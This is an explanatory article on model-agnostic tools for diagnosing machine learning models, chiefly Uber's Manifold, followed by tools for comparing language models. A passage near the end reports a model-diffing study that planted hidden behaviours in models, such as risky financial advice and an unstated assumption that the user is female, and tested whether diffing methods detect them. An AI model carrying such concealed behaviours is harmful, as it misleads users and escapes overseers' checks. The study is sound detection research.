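# Model-agnostic tools for interpreting and diagnosing machine learning models, with the Manifold framework as the main case

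## What a tool can learn from a model's inputs and outputs

A machine learning model is a program that turns a description of a case into a prediction, using rules that a training procedure has fitted to past examples. Model-agnostic tools study a model only through its inputs and outputs. They don't use its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal structure, so the same tool works on a decision tree, a neural network or a mixture of models. Data scientists use these tools to find where a model fails, compare candidate models and explain particular predictions. Manifold, a visual debugging framework that researchers at Uber and Purdue University published in 2018, is one of these tools.

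People usually judge a model by a single score over a test set, which can hide differences in the errors that models make. *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a data scientist who built twelve models to decide which of three horror writers, Edgar Allan Poe, Mary Shelley or H. P. Lovecraft, had written a short excerpt. The two best models had similar scores, 0.489 and 0.479, on an error measure where lower is better. One was a naive Bayes classifier, which combines word counts as if each word were independent evidence, and the other was a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that processes the words in sequence, forwards and backwards. When the data scientist plotted both models' predictions for each excerpt, she found that each model did better than the other on a similar number of excerpts. She also found a group of excerpts, mostly by Poe, that the network had assigned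 to Lovecraft with high probability, an error the naive Bayes model avoided.

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, has the same weakness. Two models that each classify 900 of 1,000 excerpts correctly both have 90% accuracy, whether they misclassify the same 100 excerpts or two entirely different sets of 100.

Each excerpt in this example is an instance, which is a single item in a dataset. An instance consists of feature values and, where someone has recorded it, the correct answer. A feature is one measured property of an instance, such as the number of times the word "old" occurs. The recorded answer, here the author's name, is called the ground truth, or label, but it can be wrong. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) lists noisy labels among the common quality problems in training data, so what looks like a model's error is sometimes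 an error in the label.

The measure in the horror-story case was log loss, which for one instance is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. If Poe is the author, the log loss is about 0.105 when the model gives him a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when it gives him 0.01. The score for a dataset is the average over its instances. A model that always gave each of the three authors a probability of one third would score 1.099. One of the twelve models, a simple neural network, did worse than that, with a log loss of 1.174.

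Averages of this kind can conceal a severe failure. Suppose one model gives the correct author a probability of 0.62 on each of ten excerpts, and another gives 0.99 on nine of them but makes a confident mistake on the tenth, giving the correct author only 0.0092. Both models have an average log loss of 0.478.

In a regression task, where a model predicts a quantity instead of a class, the basic measure for one instance is the residual, the predicted value minus the observed value. A model that predicts 180 bicycle rentals for an hour in which people rented 240 has a residual of −60, an under-prediction. Many statistics textbooks subtract the other way round, so it helps to check the sign convention before reading a residual plot.

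### Model-agnostic, post-hoc

A post-hoc method is one that an analyst applies to a model after training, without changing how the model was built. Most model-agnostic methods are post-hoc, but many post-hoc methods work only on certain types of model, so the two terms are not synonyms, although writers sometimes use them that way.

If a neural network outputs a patient's risk of diabetes, an engineer can compute the gradient of that output with respect to each input, which measures how quickly the risk score changes as, say, the glucose value changes slightly. The standard calculation works backwards through the network's layers using their weights. It is post-hoc because it leaves the trained network unchanged, but its reliance on the weights means it is not model-agnostic. It is of no use on a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, because the forest's output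 changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

An engineer who lacks the weights can still estimate the slope by sending the network two inputs that differ only by a small change in glucose, then dividing the change in output by the change in input. This procedure is model-agnostic, a term that describes how the slope is obtained rather than the slope itself. The procedure requires at least one extra run of the model for each feature.

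When Wang and colleagues sorted visual tools by the data each one used, they found that almost all used inputs and outputs. Only some used intermediate data, meaning activations and weights in a neural network or splitting rules in a tree. This division matched the one between model-specific and model-agnostic work. Of the 143 papers from 2016 to 2022 in their survey, 81 dealt specifically with deep learning, and the other 62 covered older types of model or offered methods general enough for any model.

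### Interpretation and diagnosis

Interpreting a model means finding out which features move its predictions, in which direction and how far, while diagnosing it means finding out where it is wrong and why. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, complain that the literature uses "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. They associate the first with how a model made a decision and the second with why. The important practical difference between interpretation and diagnosis is that an analyst can interpret a model using unlabelled instances, but to diagnose it she needs ground truth or a stand-in for it, such as a second model that disagrees with the first.

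Interpretation can lead to a diagnosis. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes a model that assigned risk scores to patients partly from their glucose readings. The analysis set every patient's glucose to one value, averaged the resulting scores, and repeated this across the range of values. The resulting curve dipped at the average reading, although risk would be expected to rise with glucose. A histogram under the curve showed that most patients had exactly that reading. The data preparation had filled in missing measurements with the average, so the model had learned to assign low risk to a value that mostly meant glucose had not been measured.

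The curve located the fault, but identifying its cause required knowing how someone had prepared the data, information that no set of input-output pairs contains. Paterakis and colleagues make this objection to explanation methods in general, since most of them deal with a model's outputs and neglect earlier decisions about data and set-up.

### Stored predictions and query access

The glucose analysis required a running model because it needed scores for hypothetical patients. Much other analysis needs only stored predictions, a saved table of model outputs that typically has one row per instance and includes the feature values and the ground truth. An analyst can use this table to compute any overall score, list the instances that a model got wrong, find those on which two models disagree, and compare the features of the errors with those of the other instances. Manifold needs only the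 instances and the results, which is convenient in a company where the models may run on different systems and one may already be out of service.

A table of a model's inputs and outputs cannot show how the model would respond to an input that is not in it. Zhang and colleagues also worked with a public dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, whose features include the time and the temperature. Suppose a model's stored predictions are high on warm afternoons. The model may depend on the temperature, the hour, or both, and if warm hours in the data are nearly always afternoon hours, the table cannot show which.

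Query access is the ability to send a model new or altered inputs and read its outputs. For example, an analyst can hold the hour at 3 p.m., change only the temperature, and see how the prediction changes. Krause and colleagues call this probing and list three sources of inputs: training data, held-out test data and simulated data. They thought simulated data was especially promising, and their own tool has sliders that let users create a hypothetical patient.

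But an invented patient has no recorded outcome, so when query access shows that the predicted risk falls as glucose moves to the average, somebody still has to judge whether it should. Query access therefore extends interpretation much further than diagnosis. Some altered inputs could also never occur, such as a midwinter night at 30 degrees, and the model's output for them may not reflect how it behaves in use. Methods that draw altered inputs at random can give different explanations on different runs. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 survey for practitioners, lists this sampling variability as a disadvantage of model-agnostic methods.

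### The 2016 argument, and its cost

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gave what became the standard case for accepting these limits instead of building a model that people can read directly. It argued against the prevailing practice of using "interpretable" models, such as short rule lists, small decision trees and linear models with few features.

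Their main point is that separating the explanation from the model lets a team use whichever model predicts best. They doubt that any short set of rules could accurately judge whether a sentence is favourable, because the task involves a large vocabulary and words such as "not" that change the meaning of the words around them. The explanation can also suit its reader. They cite one case in which people found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. The explanation doesn't have to use the model's own features either. A network may work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, while the explanation names the words themselves.

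A model-agnostic tool also keeps the same form of explanation when a team changes models. Without one, a team that replaces its rule list with a newer model has to retrain its users to understand a new kind of explanation. A shared form also makes models easier to compare. The explanations that come with a rule list and a decision tree may not be comparable, whereas applying one tool to both models produces explanations that are.

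Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "This is not bad." and two classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and an LSTM on sentence embeddings. LIME, their method for explaining single predictions, produced a bar chart of word weights for each classifier. In the LSTM's chart, both "not" and "bad" have positive weights. As they acknowledge, only the two words together produce the positive prediction, and the chart cannot show a combination. The common format therefore made the two models comparable partly by leaving out an important difference, which is that only the logistic regression actually adds up a weight for each word.

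They also concede that law or ethics may require an exact explanation, and that a few well-chosen features sometimes make an interpretable model as accurate as a black box. The case for interpretable models starts from this second point. At the same 2016 workshop, however, Krause and colleagues suggested that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability may be a false dichotomy, since people can interpret an accurate model by its behaviour. They called their own two systems "initial anecdotal evidence" for this, which seems fair.

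A more serious limitation is that different internal computations can give the same outputs on the tested data. Suppose two models predict hourly bicycle rentals. Model A predicts 100, plus 80 on working days. Model B predicts 180, minus 80 on weekends. If the test set has no public holidays, the models agree on every row, and no analysis of their stored predictions can tell them apart. But on a Tuesday that is a public holiday, A predicts 100 and B predicts 180.

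Query access would expose the difference if somebody tried a weekday holiday. With 30 yes-or-no features, though, there are over a billion possible inputs, so nobody tries them all. Some differences can't be found by any query. A decision tree that returns 180 for working days and 100 for all others matches model A on every possible input, though it contains no addition. This difference matters to anyone who wants to describe how the model arrives at its output or repair it from the inside, but not to someone who only wants to know what the model will output.

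Zhang and colleagues claim that models with correlated results usually share internal logic, so a user can understand an unfamiliar model by comparing it with a familiar one. They give no measurements to support this. Accurate models also agree simply because they are mostly right. If two models each have 90% accuracy, both must be correct on at least 80% of instances, whatever their internal logic. Agreement on errors would be better evidence of shared logic, though models A and B show that even complete agreement does not prove it.

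### Tools before Manifold

Visual tools for this kind of work appeared in quick succession from 2015. Zhang and colleagues pointed out most of the shortcomings below while presenting their own tool, so these are best read as differences in purpose.

*ModelTracker* (Amershi, Chickering and colleagues, 2015) replaced a page of summary statistics with a display of individual examples, arranged by prediction score, from which a developer could open an error directly. It remained unknown how well this would work for several models or many classes. *FeatureInsight* (Brooks, Lee and colleagues) used errors as a source of new features. In a controlled experiment, visual summaries of misclassified documents significantly helped people think of useful groups of words, but the tool was for text, and mainly for two-class problems.

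The glucose example comes from Prospector, a tool that lets data scientists change a patient's feature values and see how the prediction changes. In *Interacting with Predictions*, Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) tested it in a case study with a team working on diabetes prediction. Prospector organises the analysis around features rather than agreement between models.

*Squares*, by Ren, Amershi and colleagues, came closest to addressing the problem of the two horror-story models. It displayed the prediction scores of a classifier with many classes as a set of histograms. In a controlled study, practitioners assessed performance faster and more accurately with it than with a confusion matrix, the standard table of true classes against predicted ones. A user could put two models' histograms side by side, but the display did not connect an excerpt in one model's histogram to the same excerpt in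 the other's. Manifold's designers based their plot on that connection. Each point represents one instance, and its position combines the outputs of both models.

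## Comparing two models on the same instances

Five people designed Manifold: Jiawei Zhang and David Ebert of Purdue University, Yang Wang and Lezhi Li of Uber, and Piero Molino of Uber's AI laboratory. Zhang did the work while at Uber. Uber's engineers later called the system described in the 2018 paper a research prototype. In January 2020, *Open Sourcing Manifold, a Visual Debugging Tool for Machine Learning* (Li, 2020) announced the open-source release of the tool that grew out of that prototype.

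Manifold plots points on ordinary horizontal and vertical axes. Its name is unrelated to manifolds in geometry, which are spaces that look flat at close range, as the surface of the Earth does. Some machine learning methods search for such surfaces in data, but Manifold does not.

Zhang and colleagues divide an analyst's work into three phases, which often overlap. During inspection, the analyst compares models and picks a group of instances to explain, such as instances she already knows well or ones that share a feature value. For debugging, the most useful choice is a symptom set, their term for instances whose wrong or suspicious predictions may indicate a fault, such as those that a new model gets wrong and the older models get right.

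During explanation, the user compares the features of the symptom set with those of other instances and forms a hypothesis about the cause. During refinement, the user changes the features or the model based on that hypothesis, retrains the model and checks whether it improves.

Manifold has one screen for inspection and one for explanation. Refinement takes a lot of time and computation because every attempt requires another round of training and testing. It also isn't model-agnostic, since Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user must thoroughly understand the model's internal mechanism to turn an explanation into a sensible change.

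### Reading one cell

The inspection screen is a grid of small scatterplots, each comparing two models on one class. Rows correspond to pairs of models and columns to classes.

In the horror-story task, one cell compares the bidirectional LSTM with the naive Bayes classifier on Lovecraft. Each point is an excerpt. Its horizontal distance from zero is the probability that the LSTM assigned to Lovecraft, and the sign is positive if the LSTM predicted Lovecraft and negative if it predicted another author. The vertical position shows the same information for the naive Bayes model. Colour shows the true author, with blue for Lovecraft and red for anyone else.

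Suppose Poe wrote an excerpt and the network gives Lovecraft 0.7, Poe 0.2 and Shelley 0.1. The naive Bayes model gives Poe 0.6, Lovecraft 0.3 and Shelley 0.1. In the Lovecraft cell this excerpt is a red point at (0.7, −0.3), because only the network chose Lovecraft.

The four quadrants then sort the excerpts as follows.

| Quadrant | Which model chose this class | Blue point (the class is correct) | Red point (the class is incorrect) |
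|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, top right | Both | Both right | Both wrong |
| Q2, top left | Only the vertical-axis model | Horizontal-axis model missed it | Vertical-axis model gave a false positive |
| Q3, bottom left | Neither | Both missed it | Both rightly rejected it |
| Q4, bottom right | Only the horizontal-axis model | Vertical-axis model missed it | Horizontal-axis model gave a false positive |

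A false positive is an instance that the model wrongly assigned to the class, and a false negative is an instance of the class that the model assigned elsewhere. The correct outcomes are true positives and true negatives. An analyst looking for differences between the models would start with Q2 and Q4, because in Q1 and Q3 the models gave the same answer about this class, though their confidence may differ.

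With three classes, the class a model predicts must have a probability of at least one third, and any other class can have at most one half. Points therefore fall between 0.33 and 1 on the positive side of an axis and between −0.5 and 0 on the negative side. Points near the origin, which Zhang and colleagues describe as low-confidence predictions, indicate low confidence only in that cell's class. A point just below zero usually means that the model gave a high probability to a different class.

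### A wrong answer that counts as correct

The same Poe excerpt also appears in the other two columns. In the Poe cell it is a blue point at (−0.2, 0.6), a false negative for the network. In the Shelley cell it is a red point at (−0.1, −0.1), a true negative for both models. The key to the plot labels both models as correct there because neither chose Shelley, even though the network assigned the excerpt to the wrong author.

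This happens whenever a task has more than two classes. Each misclassified instance is a false positive in one column, a false negative in another, and a "true negative" in all the rest. With ten classes, the mistake would appear as a correct result in eight of the ten columns.

"Agreement" can mislead in the same way. If the network had assigned the Poe excerpt to Lovecraft and the naive Bayes model had assigned it to Shelley, the Poe cell would show it in Q3 as agreement, even though the predictions match only in not being Poe.

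Manifold's GT filter avoids both problems. The control panel can show every instance, remove those that are true negatives for both models (Union), or keep only those whose ground truth is the column's class (GT). Under GT, each excerpt appears in only one column for a given pair of models, and a positive coordinate means that the model named the right author. This setting hides false positives, but each one still appears as a false negative in its true author's column.

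### Keeping the grid readable

Twelve models make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, which with three classes gives 198 cells. If the analyst compares one selected model with the other eleven, 33 cells remain, or 11 if she also selects one class. With one model selected, the number of rows grows in proportion to the number of models instead of roughly with its square.

Within a cell, the user can select a whole quadrant or draw a loop around any group of points. Manifold then highlights the same instances in every other cell and shades the quadrants that contain them. A group that looks like a single cluster of errors in the Lovecraft column may turn out to be mostly Poe in the next column. When too many points overlap, the tool can draw outlines around the dense clusters instead. In one of the paper's examples, the outlines revealed a cluster of red points that the scatterplot had hidden.

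The designers also considered comparing three models at a time in a triangular plot, where each point lies nearest to the corner of the most confident model. To fit the triangle, the three scores must be rescaled to add up to one, so an instance that all three models scored 0.9 lands in the same place as one they all scored 0.1. A three-dimensional scatterplot would keep these instances apart, but the designers found it too complicated, especially with several on the screen at once, so they chose to compare models in pairs.

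### The regression version

In regression, each axis shows one model's residual. Both models over-predict in the top right quadrant and under-predict in the bottom left. In the other two quadrants, one model over-predicts and the other under-predicts. Points near the origin are the best predictions, so users have to read distance differently than in the classification plot.

The model with the smaller absolute residual did better on an instance, and the quadrant alone does not show which one that is. If the residuals are +30 and −20, the model with −20 was closer, and the average of the two predictions would be closer still, with a residual of +5. When both residuals have the same sign, the average cannot be closer than the better model, so the mixed-sign quadrants are the ones to check before averaging two models.

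Regression has no classes to use as columns, so the user picks an attribute of the data instead. For a food-delivery service, Zhang and colleagues suggest splitting the task of predicting arrival time into preparation, transport and customer pick-up, then inspecting the models on each part.

### A number for complementarity

Two models complement each other if each gets right some of what the other gets wrong. A team can then combine them into an ensemble, a model that draws on the predictions of several others. Zhang and colleagues propose scoring each cell for complementarity, so that a larger overview could shrink every scatterplot to a single coloured pixel. Points in Q2 and Q4 count as disagreements and points in Q1 and Q3 as agreements, which gives:

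score = (disagreements − agreements) / all points in the cell

The score is twice the share of instances on which the models disagree about the class, minus one. It ranges from −1 when they never disagree to +1 when they always do.

That makes the score a poor guide to whether an ensemble would help. For example, on a task with two classes and 100 instances, models A and B might both be right on 75, both wrong on 5, and disagree on 20. With two classes, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The score is (20 − 80) / 100 = −0.6.

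If A is right on ten of the disagreements and B on the other ten, each model has 85% accuracy. A perfect selector, which always picks the correct model, would reach 95%, a gain of 10 points over either. If A is instead right on all 20, A has 95% accuracy and B has 75%, so a perfect selector would do no better than A alone. The score is −0.6 in both cases.

The gain from combining two models depends on how their disagreements are split. A perfect selector's gain over the better model equals the smaller of two counts, the instances that only A gets right and the instances that only B gets right, as a share of all instances. The scatterplots already show both counts under the GT filter, as the points in Q4 and Q2 summed over the columns, but the score merges them. This gain is only an upper limit, because a real ensemble has to decide which model to trust without knowing the answer.

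The score also depends on the number of classes. When two models predict different classes, they disagree in exactly two columns and appear to agree in the others. The 20 disagreements above would give an average score of about −0.73 in a three-class task, although the models disagree just as often. Scores from tasks with different numbers of classes are therefore not comparable.

### The horror-author study

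The twelve models in the horror-story study combined seven types of algorithm with three ways of turning text into numbers. Some models used word counts. Others used TF-IDF, which reduces the weight of words that occur in many excerpts, and the rest used GloVe, a ready-made set of word embeddings. Their log losses were:

| Algorithm | Word counts | TF-IDF | GloVe embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | – | – | 0.479 |
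| Naive Bayes | 0.489 | 0.595 | – |
| Linear regression | 0.547 | 0.648 | – |
| LSTM | – | – | 0.587 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 0.783 | 0.789 | 0.703 |
| Support vector machine | 0.737 | 0.737 | – |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | – | – | 1.174 |

The data scientist concentrated on the two best models, the bidirectional LSTM and naive Bayes with word counts. She began with the excerpts that both had classified correctly, where naive Bayes tended to be more confident than the LSTM. Naive Bayes still had a slightly worse overall log loss, so it presumably lost that advantage on excerpts that at least one model got wrong.

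She then compared the word-count naive Bayes model with each of the others. The points formed a triangle on one side of the diagonal for the two linear models and the TF-IDF version of naive Bayes, showing that the word-count version did better on most excerpts. They filled a rectangle when she compared it with the bidirectional LSTM, and each model did better on a similar number of excerpts. She concluded that these two were good candidates for an ensemble, which agreed with her expectation that models that work differently complement each other. Zhang and colleagues don't report building the ensemble.

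She found the network's confident errors by filtering for cases that the network got wrong and the other model got right. In the Lovecraft cell, she drew a loop around the network's high-scoring false positives. The highlighting in the neighbouring cells showed that Shelley had written some of them, but Poe's column was shaded darker, so most were his.

On the explanation screen, she sorted words by their frequency in the selected excerpts, and "old" came first. When she sorted by frequency in Lovecraft's own excerpts, "old" was again prominent, along with "like" and "night". She reasoned that the word is typical of Lovecraft but doesn't reliably distinguish him from the other two. The suggested remedy was to remove "old" as a feature or reduce its weight.

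The paper reports no test of this remedy. This study stops before refinement, with no retrained model or new log loss, although the paper's other study, on bicycle rentals, does include a retrained model. Zhang and colleagues caution that an explanation may have no causal relationship with the symptom and needs verification.

This explanation in particular seems doubtful because the naive Bayes model works directly from word counts. A misleading "old" should affect it at least as much as the network, yet it did not assign these excerpts to Lovecraft. The remedy also suits naive Bayes rather than the network, which reads a sequence of embeddings and has no separate feature for "old" to down-weight. An engineer would have to delete or mask the word in the text.

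With query access, the data scientist could have quickly tested whether "old" caused the errors by deleting it from the selected excerpts and running the network again. If Lovecraft's probability had barely fallen, the word was not the cause. Even the stored predictions would have allowed a partial check, by counting how many of Poe's excerpts contain "old" and were classified correctly. The study shows that Manifold can quickly find a specific group of confident errors, which is useful, but it doesn't establish why the network made them.

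### Sets of predictions, and dots that stand for models

Later tools handle more models at once by leaving out part of what Manifold displays. Uber's later version replaced the grid of pairs with groups of instances formed by a clustering algorithm. In *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models*, Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues (2025) use sets instead. They first match the models' predictions with one another, then add the ground truth. For two models, this produces three sets: predictions only model A made, predictions only model B made, and predictions they share.

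SetMLVis compares object detectors, which draw boxes around things in images. In one illustration, three detectors have the same average precision of 0.5, but one finds the fronts of cars and the other two find the backs. The tool displays the comparison in the style of an UpSet plot, a bar chart with one bar for each combination of models. Three models have seven possible combinations, and twelve would have 4,095, though many might be empty.

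The method requires more than one model, predictions on exactly the same data, outputs in a shared format, and a clear rule for deciding whether two predictions agree. Manifold also requires the first three. The agreement rule gives the sets an advantage because it counts two classifiers as disagreeing when they choose different wrong classes. The disadvantage is that set membership is binary, so a prediction made with a probability of 0.51 goes into the same set as one made with 0.99.

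*VAR* (Jin, 2025) also uses scatterplots but is less closely related to Manifold. It studies Rashomon sets, which are collections of models with nearly equal performance but different structures. Each dot is a whole model, positioned by summary measures such as accuracy and F1 score. One plot contains 152 models, which would make 11,476 pairs to compare in Manifold. In a case study with credit data, some decision trees with few leaves did as well on test data as more complex ones. This helps someone choose a shortlist, but models plotted in the same place may still fail on different people.

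### When the output is free text

The same basic comparison applies to two language models, with a prompt as the instance and their responses as the predictions. But a request for an email or a story usually has no single correct response, and a response doesn't come with a table of features. Tools for comparing language models differ mainly in what they use instead of a correct answer and a feature table.

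*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) replaces ground truth with ratings from a third language model. This judge compares responses from models A and B to the same prompt and rates them on a scale from 1.5 (A is much better) to −1.5 (B is much better). Because its ratings vary between runs, users often run it several times and average the ratings. A wins the prompt if the average is above 0.3, and B wins if it is below −0.3.

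Prompt categories such as coding or email writing serve the same purpose as Manifold's columns. In place of features, the tool counts phrases of one to seven words that one model uses much more than the other. "Here's an example" might occur 150 times in A's responses and three times in B's. Users can also write their own functions, such as ones that count words or detect bulleted lists. The tool also groups the judge's stated reasons by theme, but these explain the judge's ratings rather than the models. One participant in the study made sure to read examples because the judge is not always right.

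Counting phrases doesn't measure whether a response is friendly, so *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the features. From small batches of paired responses, the model generates axes along which the responses differ, such as formal to friendly. Two judge models then label which response in each pair lies further along each axis. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system discards axes on which the judges agree poorly or the models being compared hardly differ. It then looks for new axes in the pairs whose responses the existing axes fail to distinguish.

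On conversations comparing Llama-3-70b with GPT-4, the resulting axes were 80% accurate at identifying which model wrote each response and 61% accurate at predicting which response people preferred, where guessing would give about 50%. Most differences between the models therefore had little to do with people's preferences.

Dunlap and colleagues also checked the method against differences that 200 human annotators had found between answers by people and by GPT-3.5. The method recovered most of them but missed that GPT-3.5 may make up facts. The researchers attribute such omissions to weaknesses in the model that proposes the axes. This is a serious limitation for diagnosis, since invented facts are among the errors a developer would most want to find.

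*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares models without a judge by using human-written text. It measures the probability that each of two models gives to every word in the text, given the words before it. The word that comes next in the text is the ground truth, so the negative log of its probability is again the log loss for that word. Perplexity, the usual summary for language models, is the exponential of the average log loss. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost equal perplexities per word, 9.86 and 9.80.

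The features come from another language model, which turns each word and its context into 768 numbers. Tjuatja and Neubig append the two models' probabilities for the word and train a sparse autoencoder on the resulting lists of 770 numbers. This neural network learns to rebuild each list from a small number of recurring patterns. They keep a pattern only if its words show a clear gap between the models, such as a median difference in probability of more than 0.1. A language model then describes each remaining group of words, and they correct or discard any description that doesn't fit.

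The groups that BehaviorBox finds can be very specific, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements. Larger models did better on archaic spelling and vernacular. However, perplexity puts chat models at a disadvantage because chat training isn't meant to improve the prediction of other people's documents. The chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 13.9, much worse than the original model's. BehaviorBox requires a model's word probabilities as well as the text it produces.

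A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so a single response may not represent the model. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports that users who compare sets of outputs have no shared measure of how varied the outputs are. One participant wondered whether stories with different plots were similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Some participants judged variety from a handful of outputs, while others needed hundreds.

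*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much two methods could recover when the right answer was known, using models with planted behaviours. One method asks a language model to list differences between paired responses, then groups and summarises them. The other passes the responses through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for patterns that occur more often in one set. Both methods used responses to 1,000 prompts from real conversations, with another 500 prompts for checking the findings.

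One planted model had learned to give risky financial advice, and both methods found this. The description of the harmful advice applied to response pairs for only 17 of the 500 held-out prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model in all 17. An average over all prompts could easily have hidden this difference. Only the method based on listing differences also found that the altered model wrote far shorter responses, averaging 68 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 496 for the other model.

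The other planted model had learned to assume that the user was female, and neither method found this. Both reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers, which an analyst might easily have taken for the whole difference. Kempf and colleagues investigated the failure and found that none of the model's responses to their prompts stated the assumption. Few of the prompts called for it, so better prompts might have helped.

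They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, warns that some methods for comparing models' internals can report a feature as new when training has only changed how the model represents it.

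## Grouping instances by prediction error

Users of the 2018 prototype picked out groups of instances by eye, selecting a quadrant or drawing a loop around points. The version Uber put into everyday use forms the groups automatically. It computes each model's loss on each instance, clusters instances with similar losses into segments, and shows the distribution of each model's losses in each segment. Lezhi Li and a colleague described this version on Uber's engineering blog in January 2019, and the open-source release a year later uses the same method.

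The engineers chose a chart with loss on the horizontal axis, a row for each segment and a colour for each model. A curve shows how many of the segment's instances have each level of loss, and a cross marks the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The engineers had also considered plotting each instance as a point, with its loss on one axis and one of its features on the other. There were too many points for patterns to stand out, it was hard to know which feature to plot, and every extra model made comparison harder.

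All the models fit into one chart, so an analyst with twelve models doesn't need a scatterplot for each of the 66 pairs. But the curves don't show how two models' losses compare on the same instance. Two models with identical curves in a segment may have the same loss on every instance, or one may do well where the other does badly. Clustering tends to separate the instances where one model does better from those where the other does, but only if the user asks for enough segments.

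### From predictions to losses

The project's README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms copied in May 2025, lists three inputs: the features of each instance, each model's predictions, and the ground truth. For a classifier, the predictions give a probability for every class. All three inputs must list the instances in the same order because the uploaded files have no index column. If one file is sorted differently, the tool will match predictions to the wrong instances.

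In the README's example, three models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the correct class of the first instance. The clustering algorithm represents this instance by the models' log losses, as the point (0.11, 0.36, 0.92), and does not use its features at this stage. For regression, the default measure is the squared error, which discards the sign of the residual. An over-prediction of 60 bicycles and an under-prediction of 60 both become 3,600, although the prototype's scatterplots distinguished them.

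The instances should come from data the models did not see in training. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), which is unrelated to Uber's tool, points out that deep learning models often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to study.

The README recommends 10,000 to 15,000 instances and suggests taking a random sample of anything larger. A sample of that size is usually enough to find common problems but can miss rare ones. If a fault affects 200 rows in a million, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about two of them.

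### K-means on eight instances

Manifold forms its segments with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of segments, and the algorithm starts with that many centres. It assigns each instance to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its instances, and repeats these two steps until no instance changes segment. With two models, the squared distance between two instances is the squared difference in model A's loss plus the squared difference in model B's.

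Suppose two models classify eight deliveries as late or on time, and the user asks for three segments. The algorithm starts with centres at instances 1, 5 and 7.

| Instance | A's probability for the correct class | B's probability for the correct class | A's loss | B's loss | First segment | Final segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
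| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 3 | 3 |

Instance 6 first joins segment 3, because its squared distance from instance 7 is about 0.5, compared with 1.1 from instance 5. The centres then move to the averages of their segments. Segment 2's centre moves to (0.16, 1.96), and instance 8 pulls segment 3's centre out to (1.84, 1.84). The squared distance from instance 6 is now about 0.7 to segment 2's centre and 0.9 to segment 3's, so it moves to segment 2. After the centres move again, no other instance changes segment and the algorithm stops.

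| Segment | Instances | A's average loss | B's average loss | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Easy for both |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.42 | 1.84 | Hard for B only |
| 3 | 7, 8 | 2.30 | 1.96 | Hard for both |

The analyst has to supply the segment descriptions, and they are only approximate. Instance 6 is in the segment that looks hard only for model B, but model A also got it wrong because it gave the correct class a probability of only 0.4. K-means groups losses by distance and ignores the threshold between right and wrong predictions.

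The result also depends on the starting centres. If the algorithm starts from instances 1, 7 and 8, it puts instance 7 with 4, 5 and 6 and leaves instance 8 alone in a segment. The total squared distance between instances and their centres, the standard measure for k-means, is 1.83 for this grouping and 1.92 for the first, so this grouping is slightly better. Model A's loss of 3.00 on instance 8 puts it so far from the others that isolating it reduces the total.

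Log loss makes this kind of result more likely because it exaggerates differences between confident errors. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 for the correct class differ more in log loss than probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. K-means may therefore use a segment to separate very bad errors from slightly worse ones, when the analyst would rather separate errors from correct predictions.

The tool can also plot the raw prediction score, which avoids this stretching. Uber's safety team used it to study a model that flags trips at risk of a safety incident. They kept only trips whose correct label was positive, increased the number of segments, and compared the segments below the model's decision threshold with those above it. The segments below the threshold therefore contained only false negatives.

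### The Uber Eats case

The Uber Eats team had added features to a model that predicts delivery times, but its overall performance barely changed. They used Manifold to compare the original model with the new one, which differed only in the extra features. Manifold divided the test data into four segments. The new model did slightly better in only one of them, the segment where the original model's losses had been highest. Uber's engineers concluded that the features were valuable because they seemed to help with some of the hardest cases.

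An improvement in one segment can leave the overall average almost unchanged. If the hardest segment contains 5% of deliveries and its average loss falls by 0.10, the overall average falls by only 0.005. The engineers don't report the size of the segment or of the improvement, so readers can't tell from their account how much the features helped.

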